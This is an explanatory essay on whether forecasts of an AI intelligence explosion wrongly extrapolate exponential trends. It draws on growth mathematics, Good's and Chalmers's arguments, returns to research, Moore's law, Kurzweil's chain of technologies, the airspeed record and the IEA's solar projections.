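# Exponentialism: do forecasts of runaway AI mistake S-curves for exponentials?

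## Exponential growth, S-curves and the intelligence explosion argument

Exponentialism is the assumption that a quantity that has grown exponentially will keep doing so. The word comes from an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) on mistaken predictions about artificial intelligence. One of those predictions was an intelligence explosion, often called the singularity, in which AI becomes better than people at AI research and then improves by itself, with each improvement speeding up the next. Brooks blamed this prediction largely on exponentialism. Other critics have since argued more specifically that the forecasters are looking at the lower part of an S-curve, where growth is still nearly exponential, and have overlooked the part where it levels off.

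Judging the accusation requires knowing how different kinds of growth behave and exactly what the forecasters claim. They claim more than that an upward trend will continue.

### Three laws of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains a constant percentage per unit of time. With x for the quantity, t for time and a for the growth rate, the law is

dx/dt = ax

The left-hand side is the speed at which x changes, which is proportional to the current size of x. The doubling time is therefore constant. At 10 percent a year (a = 0.1), x takes about seven years to double, whether it is growing from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

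The standard S-curve, the logistic curve, has one extra factor:

dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket and the growth rate both shrink towards zero. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where x is half of K. An epidemic follows roughly this course because the virus runs out of people to infect.

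Growth can also be faster than exponential, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The simplest case is hyperbolic growth:

dx/dt = ax²

When the percentage growth rate of x rises in proportion to x, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If x starts at 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − at), where a is the initial growth rate, and x reaches infinity at t = 1/a. No real quantity can become infinite, so the growth law must break down by then.

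The table starts all three at 1 with a = 0.1 per year, and gives the S-curve a ceiling of 100.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 6.9 | 7.4 | |
| 30 | 16.9 | 20.1 | |
| 46 | 50 | 99 | |
| 60 | 80 | 403 | |
| 100 | 99.6 | 22,026 | |

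After one year the three curves differ by less than 1 percent. The hyperbolic curve diverges within the decade, but the exponential and the S-curve stay within 2 percent of each other throughout. An analyst with measurements accurate to within 10 percent would need about 25 years of data, over which x would rise more than tenfold, to tell the S-curve from the exponential. This is one reason forecasters struggle to predict inflection points.

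Exponential growth may also be too slow to count as an "explosion". The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that an intelligence that doubled every two years would still need twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most authors who model an intelligence explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. Such a curve needs a separate argument, because extrapolating an exponential trend can't produce it.

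### Good's argument

The intelligence explosion argument dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

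Good's argument is about feedback, in which research produces a machine that then does the research itself. It uses no growth rate or chart. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but no premise of the argument depends on the date.

If a human team of constant size and talent raises an AI's capability by 10 percent a year, that capability grows exponentially. If the AI then takes over the research, and this feedback makes the yearly percentage rise in proportion to the AI's own capability, the constant rate a becomes ax and the exponential law becomes the hyperbolic one. The weak point, as the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) recognised in *The Singularity*, is whether the percentage would really rise like that. He called the necessary assumption a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence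 always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines improves on the last by 10 percent, the forty-ninth improvement takes the series past a hundred times its starting level. If the gains shrink instead, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

Chalmers also distinguished Good's argument from the "speed explosion" argument, which does rest on a trend line. It assumes that computers double in speed every two years until human-level AI takes over designing them. Because the AI designers run on the faster computers they produce, each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on the dangers of AI, published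 a version of this argument in 1996 and predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate that relied on extending hardware trends. According to Chalmers, he later stopped supporting both the date and the argument. Yudkowsky (2007) treated "Accelerating Change", whose strong form holds that technology follows smooth and typically exponential curves, as a different school of thought from "Intelligence Explosion". Chalmers himself thought hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive, but he still defended Good's argument.

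So Brooks was only partly right. He described the singularity as self-improving AI combined with an unending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Without that endless doubling, the argument for a speed explosion fails, but Good's argument doesn't depend on it and has to be answered separately.

### The trend objection and the feedback objection

Critics have made two objections under the name "exponentialism", and someone can accept either and reject the other. The trend objection is that forecasters take a measured curve and extend it past the point where growth of that kind levels off. The feedback objection is that AI may well contribute to AI research, but each round of improvement will yield less than the last, so the process will fade before it can run away.

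*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania and its Wharton school, is a recent statement of the trend objection. The researchers reanalysed a well-known chart by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The chart tracks the time horizon of successive models, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They fitted an S-curve to the data and found the inflection point in June 2025, eight months before they published. They think that each technology follows its own S-curve, and that overall progress stays exponential only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. They considered training models to reason step by step the latest such breakthrough. They presented this as a competing hypothesis and said continued exponential growth was also plausible.

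In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers credited to the same breakthrough, reasoning models. The two groups agree on what recently raised the scores but disagree about whether it was a single wave.

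Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who also taught at Singularity University, quantified the feedback objection in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He compared designing intelligence to computational chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods need computing time that grows with the square of the problem's size. If the comparison holds, an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a successor about 40 percent more intelligent than itself, since the square root of 2 is 1.41. The next improvement would be only 19 percent, the one after that 9 percent, and the series would level off at double the intelligence of the first AI.

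This calculation reaches a plateau because it gives each machine only one try at the problem. Suppose instead that the machines can keep working, that reaching intelligence x takes x² units of work in total, and that a mind of intelligence x does x units of work a year. Then x rises by the same amount every year, with no plateau and no explosion. For exponential growth, the total work must rise only in proportion to x, and for runaway growth it must rise more slowly than that. This fits Naam's broader conclusion that intelligence won't take off unless the difficulty of creating it scales linearly or very close to linearly. Researchers who defend the possibility of an explosion write the same condition as r > 1, where r, the returns to research, is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A square law amounts to r = 0.5.

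Whether AI research meets the condition is an empirical question, and the general record of research gives the sceptics some support. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy suggests that designing machines may be like chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements. By the post's calculation, if intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it rises barely faster than a straight line, so Good was not justified in saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

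These comparisons omit the feedback in Good's loop, where every success adds to the research force. Discovering a drug does not make the next generation of chemists any cleverer. In the loop, ideas get harder to find while the researchers get better, and the outcome depends on which happens faster. Naam's other example, the chipmaker Intel, comes closer because Intel uses its own chips to design better ones. The doubling time of its products stayed roughly constant instead of shrinking, but its designers were still human, and their numbers and abilities did not double along with the chips. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He replied that small differences in ability can produce large differences in output, and gave the example of Alan Turing, whose brain was not so far from the average one but produced the computer.

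Some people on the other side of the argument also accept that growth must end. Davidson and Houlden (2025) built a ceiling into their equations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that has done much of the modelling of AI-driven progress. Without a ceiling, any r above 1 sends software capability to infinity in finite time. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes several feedback loops that could weaken separately. The software loop has the shortest delays, and slower loops run through chip technology and chip production, so a failure of the software loop alone would not rule out an explosion. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects faster progress, and Davidson and Houlden place its forecast towards the aggressive end of their own range. Scott Alexander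 replied to the Wharton authors in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), whose title uses another word for S-curves. He agrees that no process can grow forever, but objects to critics who simply assume that the curve is bending now.

Sceptics have also moved closer to the other camp. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) sympathises with the sceptics but thinks their best arguments concern the speed and scale of what is coming, not its direction.

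Microchips, aircraft, solar power, METR's chart and the growth of compute (the computing power that developers use to train and run AI) all test the trend objection. The model of AI improving its own software and the speed-up that METR measured at the AI company Anthropic in 2026 test the feedback objection. World population and *AI 2027* bear on both objections, since each involves a measured trend and a reason for it to accelerate.

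### The height of the ceiling

A forecaster who mistakes an S-curve for an exponential can still be right about whether a danger will arrive and roughly when. If some danger begins when x reaches 10, the exponential curve in the table gets there after 23 years and the S-curve after 24. Anyone who had insisted that the growth must level off would have been correct, but the leveling off would have delayed the danger by only one year. With a ceiling of 8 instead of 100, the danger would never arrive, even though the two S-curves are only 7 percent apart after five years.

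Alexander illustrates this with a sketch in which a line marked "High" represents some worrying level of AI capability. The curve will certainly bend, but that doesn't show whether it will bend above or below the line. To argue that AI will stay below the worrying level, critics need separate evidence that the ceiling is low.

Progress can appear to level off because of how it is measured. A test score cannot pass 100 percent, so a chart of scores flattens even if the models keep improving. Ge and colleagues note that METR introduced the time horizon partly because it has no such upper bound. Chalmers raises a related difficulty with measuring intelligence. Switching to a different scale, such as a logarithmic one, can make an explosion disappear from the chart even though the machines are the same.

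Chalmers thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the limits of what physics allows, because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the maximum just recently. That is a fair reason to doubt that the ceiling is at the human level, but it doesn't show how much higher the ceiling is. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could still become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI has taken over all AI research, though they warn that this is among their shakiest assumptions. A feedback process could also stall well short of any physical limit, as it does in Naam's calculation. But even there, the first AI starts out twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it, which Naam considers far beyond the first smarter-than-human machine, and progress levels off at four times the team's intelligence.

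## Moore's law, the iPod and the airspeed record

*The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, an essay by Brooks, describes seven habits of thought that lead to bad predictions. He illustrates one of them, exponentialism, with an example from his own past. In the early 2000s he ran a large computing laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had to help raise money for more than 90 research groups. To show sponsors how fast things were changing, he charted how much storage an iPod costing about $400 had each year. The amount doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 gigabytes in 2007. He would then extend the line a few years and ask the sponsors what people would do with all that memory in their pockets.

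Ten more doublings would have put about 160,000 gigabytes into a $400 iPod by 2017. The largest iPhone that year, which cost more than $400, held 256 gigabytes, and the largest iPod held 128, less than the 2007 model. Brooks argues that growth slowed because buyers had no reason to pay for more than 160 gigabytes, which was enough for any reasonable person's music collection. *Technology Evolution* (2001) pointed out that most research on technological change dealt with supply rather than demand, although firms develop what they see an opportunity to sell.

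Storage technology also improved more slowly than Brooks's chart suggested, so demand was not the only limit. The largest desktop hard drives grew from 1,000 gigabytes in 2007 to about 12,000 ten years later, whereas doubling every year would have multiplied their capacity by about a thousand. Even customers who wanted 160,000 gigabytes for music could not have got them. Buyers had enough storage for music, and demand grew again only years later, when people began filling their phones with photographs and video. In 2025 Apple started selling an iPhone with 2,000 gigabytes.

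Brooks gives three reasons why an exponential trend can fail. The process can hit a physical limit, customers can stop wanting more, or the growth may never have been exponential. He put AI in the last category because deep learning, the method behind the AI boom, had taken thirty years to develop, nobody had predicted its success, and no physical process set a timetable for the next advance. That was a reasonable description in 2017. Developers have since found that language models improve fairly predictably with more computing power, so AI now has a driver of progress that Brooks thought it lacked, although a very expensive one.

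### Brooks's later forecasts

Brooks was once more enthusiastic about exponentials. His 2004 magazine column, *The Other Exponentials*, was about technologies besides computer chips that were improving very quickly. Since 2018 he has published predictions with dates attached and graded them every New Year's Day. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well and that, if anything, he had been slightly too optimistic.

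Brooks had failed to foresee one exponential, however. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he made his predictions, and 582 times eight years later. He calculates that this total grew by 38 percent a year, which he calls a very high rate for any complex technology. SpaceX was its own customer for about half the launches, mostly to build its Starlink satellite network. It therefore created much of the demand that sustained the growth, the reverse of what happened with the iPod.

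The scorecard also has an example of exponential growth that would take centuries to have a practical effect. In 2001 a quantum computer found the prime factors of 15, a number four binary digits (bits) long. By late 2024 the record was a 35-bit number, so the size of the numbers had doubled 31 times in 23 years. But each doubling adds only one bit, and the encryption that protects internet traffic uses numbers of at least 1,024 bits. At the same rate, quantum computers would need more than 700 years to factor numbers that long (Brooks says 500). Better error correction could make the whole extrapolation irrelevant. Brooks doubts that it will arrive within ten years, but that is an engineering judgement that the trend line can't confirm.

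In the August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks blamed many bad predictions on confusing processes that run at different speeds. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can spread within months. Software usually takes twenty years or more to reach mass use, hardware takes longer, and a technology must be in large-scale use for over fifty years before it reshapes the world economy. Brooks saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. In 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

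Most of these delays concern how technology spreads through the economy. An intelligence explosion would begin inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research without waiting for factories or customers. The delay of ten to twenty years for new ideas is more relevant, but Brooks also describes a "gold rush phase" after a breakthrough, when major improvements arrive every six months or so. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people had made the same mistake about every technology in his examples. His warning about enthusiasm is fair, but it doesn't answer Good's argument, which concerns a technology that does the research itself, something none of Brooks's examples did.

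### What Moore's law consisted of

In 1965 the chemist Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Brooks notes that Moore had only four data points and extended the line by only ten years, to about 65,000 components in 1975. The growth lasted for about fifty years, but the doubling time lengthened from one year to more than two. Anyone who had extended the original rate over those fifty years would have been badly wrong, because doubling every year multiplies a quantity by about a million billion, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 34 million.

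Brooks attributes the long life of Moore's law to the digital nature of computing. A chip only needs to detect whether a charge is present, so engineers can keep halving the number of electrons without changing the result, until so few remain that quantum effects dominate.

People often use "Moore's law" for several trends at once, including the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up most of a chip), their speed, the power they need and their cost. For decades these improved together. The reason was a relationship that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

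P = CV²f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the number of times it switches per second. Suppose engineers make a transistor 1.4 times smaller in each direction. Twice as many now fit into the same area. Capacitance and voltage can both fall by a factor of 1.4, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times faster. Power per transistor then halves, because C falls to 0.7, V² to 0.5, and f rises to 1.4. With twice as many transistors each using half the power, the chip runs no hotter than before. This is Dennard scaling, and it gave customers more transistors and faster ones at no cost in heat.

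It broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and lowering the voltage at which it switches on by a tenth of a volt increases the leakage about tenfold. By then leakage already wasted a large part of a chip's power, so voltages stayed near one volt. The table shows what one more round of shrinking does in each case, ignoring leakage.

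| Effect of one round of shrinking | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, speed rises | Voltage fixed, speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

With the voltage fixed, a manufacturer that kept raising the speed would double the heat per square millimetre with every generation. Desktop processors already produced around 100 watts, close to what a fan could remove, so manufacturers stopped raising the speed. Intel's 386 processor ran at 16 megahertz (million cycles per second) in 1985, and its Pentium 4 reached 3,800 in 2004, a doubling about every 2.4 years. Intel cancelled a 4,000-megahertz version the same year. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chip reached 6,200 megahertz in short bursts, while the old trend would have produced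 about 1,200,000.

Transistor counts kept rising because engineers could still make transistors smaller. They used new insulating materials to reduce leakage and built transistors as upright fins, which gave better control over the current. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up only work that can be divided among them. If a tenth of a program has to run step by step, no number of cores can make the whole program more than ten times faster. The calculations in a neural network divide well, which is one reason AI kept benefiting from new chips after most software had stopped getting much faster.

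The transistor count itself obscures a slowdown in density. A Pentium 4 from early 2004 had 125 million transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. That is a doubling every two years, as Moore's law predicts. But the H100 also has seven times the area. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.8 years, though comparing two such different chips is imprecise.

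A forecaster who extended Moore's law in 2004 would therefore have predicted transistor counts well but overestimated clock speed by a factor of about 200. This matters for the "speed explosion" argument, which depends on computers continuing to get faster. Total calculations per second kept growing quickly, but a train of thought whose steps must happen in sequence gains much less from that growth than the argument assumes.

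### The rising cost of each doubling

The steady doubling of chip density required more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research spending of Intel, Samsung and more than two dozen other chipmakers and equipment manufacturers, then divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have paid for. This number had grown 18-fold since 1971. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a stable 35 percent a year (compounded continuously), which means it doubled every two years.

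If each researcher had remained as productive as in 1971, an 18-fold increase in research would have made the growth rate 18 times higher. Bloom and colleagues conclude that research productivity instead fell by an average of 6.8 percent a year. Even with the narrowest definition of relevant research, it fell by a factor of eight between 1971 and 2014. The line on the chart stayed smooth because the industry kept hiring, which it could afford to do because the market for chips kept growing.

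According to a comment in the *Must-Read* series from Equitable Growth, an American economics think tank, constant exponential growth should not be treated as the natural baseline. By the comment's count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling had to take them to 64 million times, so on this view it was unsurprising that it required many more researchers than the first.

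The same figures give an estimate of r, the returns to research, with chip density in place of software capability. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 4.2 doublings, while density doubled nearly 22 times at the rate Bloom and colleagues assume. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. Strictly, r refers to cumulative effort, but when effort grows at a steady rate, its running total grows at almost the same rate. On the narrowest measure of research, r is about seven.

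Both values are far above 1, the threshold for runaway growth. The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from a field where the returns to research were very high. Moore's law still did not run away, because the research workforce did not double each time the number of transistors on a chip did, and a new factory took years to build. The evidence from chips supports the claim that progress gets harder, but not the stronger claim that feedback must die out. The returns in AI software may differ from those in chips.

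### Kurzweil's chain of technologies

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, replied to critics who pointed out that Moore's law must end. He agreed that every technology follows an S-curve, but argued that as a technology approaches its limits, the pressure to find a replacement grows, and the next technology starts a new S-curve before the last one has flattened. In his view, growth across the whole series therefore remains exponential.

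Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy over the twentieth century. It covered five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law applied only to the last of these, and the growth had begun decades before the chip was invented. Kurzweil estimated that the growth was faster than exponential, since the doubling time had shrunk from about three years at the start of the century to about one year at the end.

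That is better evidence than a single curve, because the trend continued through several changes of technology. But it still led Kurzweil to expect too much. He predicted that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. A $1,600 Nvidia graphics card released in late 2022 performed about 80 thousand billion ordinary calculations per second, or around eight times as many at the low precision that AI programs can use. Per dollar, that is 50 to 400 times less than he forecast. Computing power per dollar had kept growing, but its doubling time had not kept getting shorter.

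Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised the argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They pointed out that Kurzweil's law is not a law of physics but a description of a past pattern, which could end. They also thought that faster hardware would be of little use without software as capable as the human mind, which would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think. They expected progress towards that understanding to slow because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to learn more.

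Kurzweil answered that individual inventions are unpredictable but their combined effect need not be, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. He also cited a planning problem on which better algorithms had brought a 43,000-fold speed-up over fifteen years, compared with a thousandfold from faster processors. The gas comparison is weak, since a gas has vast numbers of molecules and Kurzweil had five computing technologies. But Allen and Greaves were wrong about what the software would require. Although the complexity brake may well slow brain science, AI developers avoided it by training large networks on text, which produced today's language models without a detailed theory of human thought.

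The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis applied the S-curve to the chain as a whole. In a 2002 paper he collected lists of the most important turning points in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to modern technology, and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the rate at which they occurred. He preferred the logistic curve, which implied that the pace of change had already peaked and would decline. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) he argued that what Kurzweil saw as exponential growth was the early part of a larger S-curve.

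Modis is surely right that a chain of S-curves can level off too. His date for the peak is much less convincing. It depends on which events count as turning points, and it assumes that those events, such as the origin of life and the invention of the internet, are comparable in importance. Kurzweil used similar lists to reach the opposite conclusion.

### The airspeed record

Forecasters had already applied Kurzweil's argument to the speed of vehicles. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), the former rocket engineer G. Harry Stine described a curve that US Air Force researchers had drawn in 1953, running from walking through horses, ships, trains and aeroplanes to rockets. Each kind of vehicle got faster and then levelled off at its practical limit, but a new kind always took over, so the combined curve kept getting steeper. According to Stine, the Air Force used the curve that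 year to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957.

Encouraged by this success, Stine followed the curve further. It rose faster than an exponential and became vertical in 1982, so he predicted that people would travel at "near-infinite speeds" by then. He had no idea how, but he took the curve as a sign that a breakthrough was coming. From other curves, he concluded that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the Sun produces. He considered ordinary exponential forecasts too conservative. The Apollo 10 astronauts reached almost 25,000 miles per hour in 1969, and by 1982 nobody had gone any faster. A 1996 post headed *PREDICTION* credited Stine's article with many of the key ideas behind the singularity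 and called his speed forecast deeply flawed.

The official airspeed record, which covers crewed aircraft that take off under their own power, shows the same rise and halt in more detail.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 26 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston | 127 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston | 267 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston | 441 |
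| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 469 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 606 |
| 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | Jet | 822 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,132 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 2,070 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 2,193 |

Propeller aircraft hit a physical limit on speed. A propeller's tips move through the air faster than the aircraft does, and as they approach the speed of sound, drag rises sharply and the propeller loses efficiency. Enthusiasts have kept trying, and in 2017 a modified Second World War fighter reached 532 miles per hour in level flight, only 13 percent more than the 1939 record. Jet engines had taken over long before then, as one would expect from Kurzweil's argument.

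The airspeed record for jets also rose unevenly. By 1953 it was just below the speed of sound, and two years later it was only a little above it. Then the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised the record by 310 miles per hour in a single flight. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, this equaled 19 years of progress at the previous average rate of 16 miles per hour a year. From then until 1965, the record rose by an average of 129 miles per hour a year. At that rate, it would have reached nearly 3,500 miles per hour by 1976. Instead, the SR-71, an American spy plane, reached 2,193 miles per hour that year, which is still the record fifty years later.

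Between 1906 and 1976 the airspeed record doubled about every 11 years on average. At that rate it would have reached more than 50,000 miles per hour by 2026, about twice the speed a spacecraft needs to escape Earth's gravity.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the airspeed record as an example of a real S-curve made up of several technologies. As he understands it, the last of them, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, the speed of the SR-71, and nobody had the economic or political will to develop anything better. A ramjet is a jet engine that has no compressor and relies on the aircraft's speed to compress the incoming air. Alexander has the technology slightly wrong. The SR-71 flew with turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed. The Lockheed X-7, an uncrewed test vehicle with a true ramjet, had already reached over 4,600 kilometres per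 hour (2,881 miles per hour) in the 1950s.

For the SR-71 the limit was heat. Air that comes to rest against a fast aircraft heats up to a temperature of about

T = T₀(1 + 0.2M²)

where T₀ is the temperature of the surrounding air, measured from absolute zero, and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. High in the stratosphere, where the air is at about −56 °C, this gives roughly 120 °C at Mach 2, 420 °C at Mach 3.3 and over 1,000 °C at Mach 5. The SR-71 set its record at about Mach 3.3, and its engines could take in air no hotter than 427 °C. Going much faster would have required different engines and a different airframe.

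Engineers knew how to build faster machines. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane launched in midair from a bomber, reached 4,519 miles per hour with a pilot on board. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at more than 6,700 miles per hour with a scramjet, an engine in which the air stays supersonic throughout. But few customers had any use for such speeds. Satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot, and ballistic missiles could deliver bombs faster than any aircraft. Lockheed built only 32 SR-71s, and the US Air Force retired the last of them in 1998. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it used a lot of fuel, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land. Today's airliners cruise at about the same speed as the first big passenger jets of the late 1950s.

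The physical limit applied to one type of engine, but a lack of buyers kept other types from replacing it. Kurzweil's chain needs both a better technology and somebody who will pay for it. Chipmakers had a growing market that could fund an 18-fold increase in research, while the buyers for very fast aircraft were a few governments, which found other ways to do the same job.

Alexander thinks a smart engineer and a smart economist could have predicted that speeds would stop climbing. Perhaps they could, but Stine had worked on rockets, and his curve came from Air Force researchers. Although those researchers knew that each vehicle has limits, Stine still expected the next one to arrive on schedule.

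### Do technologies follow S-curves at all?

Kurzweil and Modis both assumed that individual technologies follow S-curves, as do many critics of AI forecasts. In 2005 the marketing scholars Sood and Tellis tested this on 14 technologies for lighting, computer memory, displays and printers. The performance of most of them stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, so a chart looked more like an irregular staircase than an S. This contradicted the standard view among business scholars, which held that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and then levels off at a higher plateau.

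Rival technologies could also overtake each other more than once. Gas-discharge lamps, which produce light by sending a current through a gas, stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps back in front. An S-curve fitted during the stagnation would have set their ceiling too low.

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) turned the staircase into a forecasting model called "Step And Wait". On 25 technologies, it gave better predictions than Moore's law and several other standard growth models. They also found that Moore's law did not hold for technology in general, and that no fixed rate of improvement suited every technology even within a single market.

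This staircase pattern is a problem for both sides of the argument about exponentialism. A few years of rapid growth may be a single step, as with the Fairey Delta 2, in which case it would be a mistake to extrapolate from them. But a plateau is equally poor evidence of a ceiling, since most of these technologies had several plateaus. In 1955 the airspeed record seemed to be levelling off near the speed of sound, but it more than doubled in the next ten years.

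## Solar power forecasts that levelled off too early

Forecasters can also expect a curve to bend long before it does. The best-known example is solar power, which Scott Alexander lists among the worst cases of people seeing an S-curve too soon. Every year the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* with projections for each source of electricity. For most of the past two decades it projected that the world would keep adding about as much solar capacity each year as it had just added. Yearly additions actually rose from about half a gigawatt in 2002 to more than 600 in 2025. (A gigawatt, or GW, is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, although solar panels reach their rated output only in strong sunshine.)

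### Hoekstra's chart

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, charted the solar capacity the world added each year against the agency's projections in each edition of the *Outlook*. Actual additions climb steeply, while each edition's projection starts from the latest, higher figure and then runs almost flat. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017) quotes Hoekstra as saying that every edition since 2002 had "assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract".

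In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world would have 180 GW of solar power in total by 2024. pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth* cites an Energy Watch Group report that the world reached that total in January 2015. By the end of 2024 it had more than 2,000 GW. According to ScienceAlert, the IEA expected in early 2016 that additions would be about 50 GW a year, then level out and start to decline from 2017. The IEA's *Solar PV grew faster than any other fuel in 2016* reports that additions rose by 50 percent that year, to about 75 GW.

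The 2018 edition's baseline scenario had additions slowly falling to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2023 the world added 456 GW, according to REN21's *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025). The 2025 edition included a scenario based on existing policies in which additions stall at around their 2024 level and average 540 GW a year until 2035, pv magazine reported. Actual additions reached 605 GW in 2025, according to IEA figures in pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

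### The agency's defence

The IEA told DW, the German broadcaster, that its critics shared "a common misconception about the purpose of the Outlook", which contains scenarios and not forecasts. A scenario is a calculation of what would happen if certain assumptions held, not a prediction that they will. The one Hoekstra used, the New Policies Scenario, assumed that policy would stay more or less constant, with governments renewing existing policies as they expired. By this argument, the agency had not made a mistake if governments then did more for solar power than the scenario assumed.

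That is a reasonable defence of one edition, but it doesn't explain why the projections missed in the same direction for so long. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey pointed out that they were inconsistent. Solar power had grown quickly under existing policies, so keeping those policies should have kept it growing. The cost of solar panels had also fallen by 20 to 25 percent with each doubling of the total ever produced. The world had about 500 GW at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for another twenty years would have multiplied that by five and, if costs kept to the same pattern, made panels 40 to 50 percent cheaper. It is hard to see why annual sales would stay flat while panels became that much cheaper. Koomey suspected that the agency's model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid could take.

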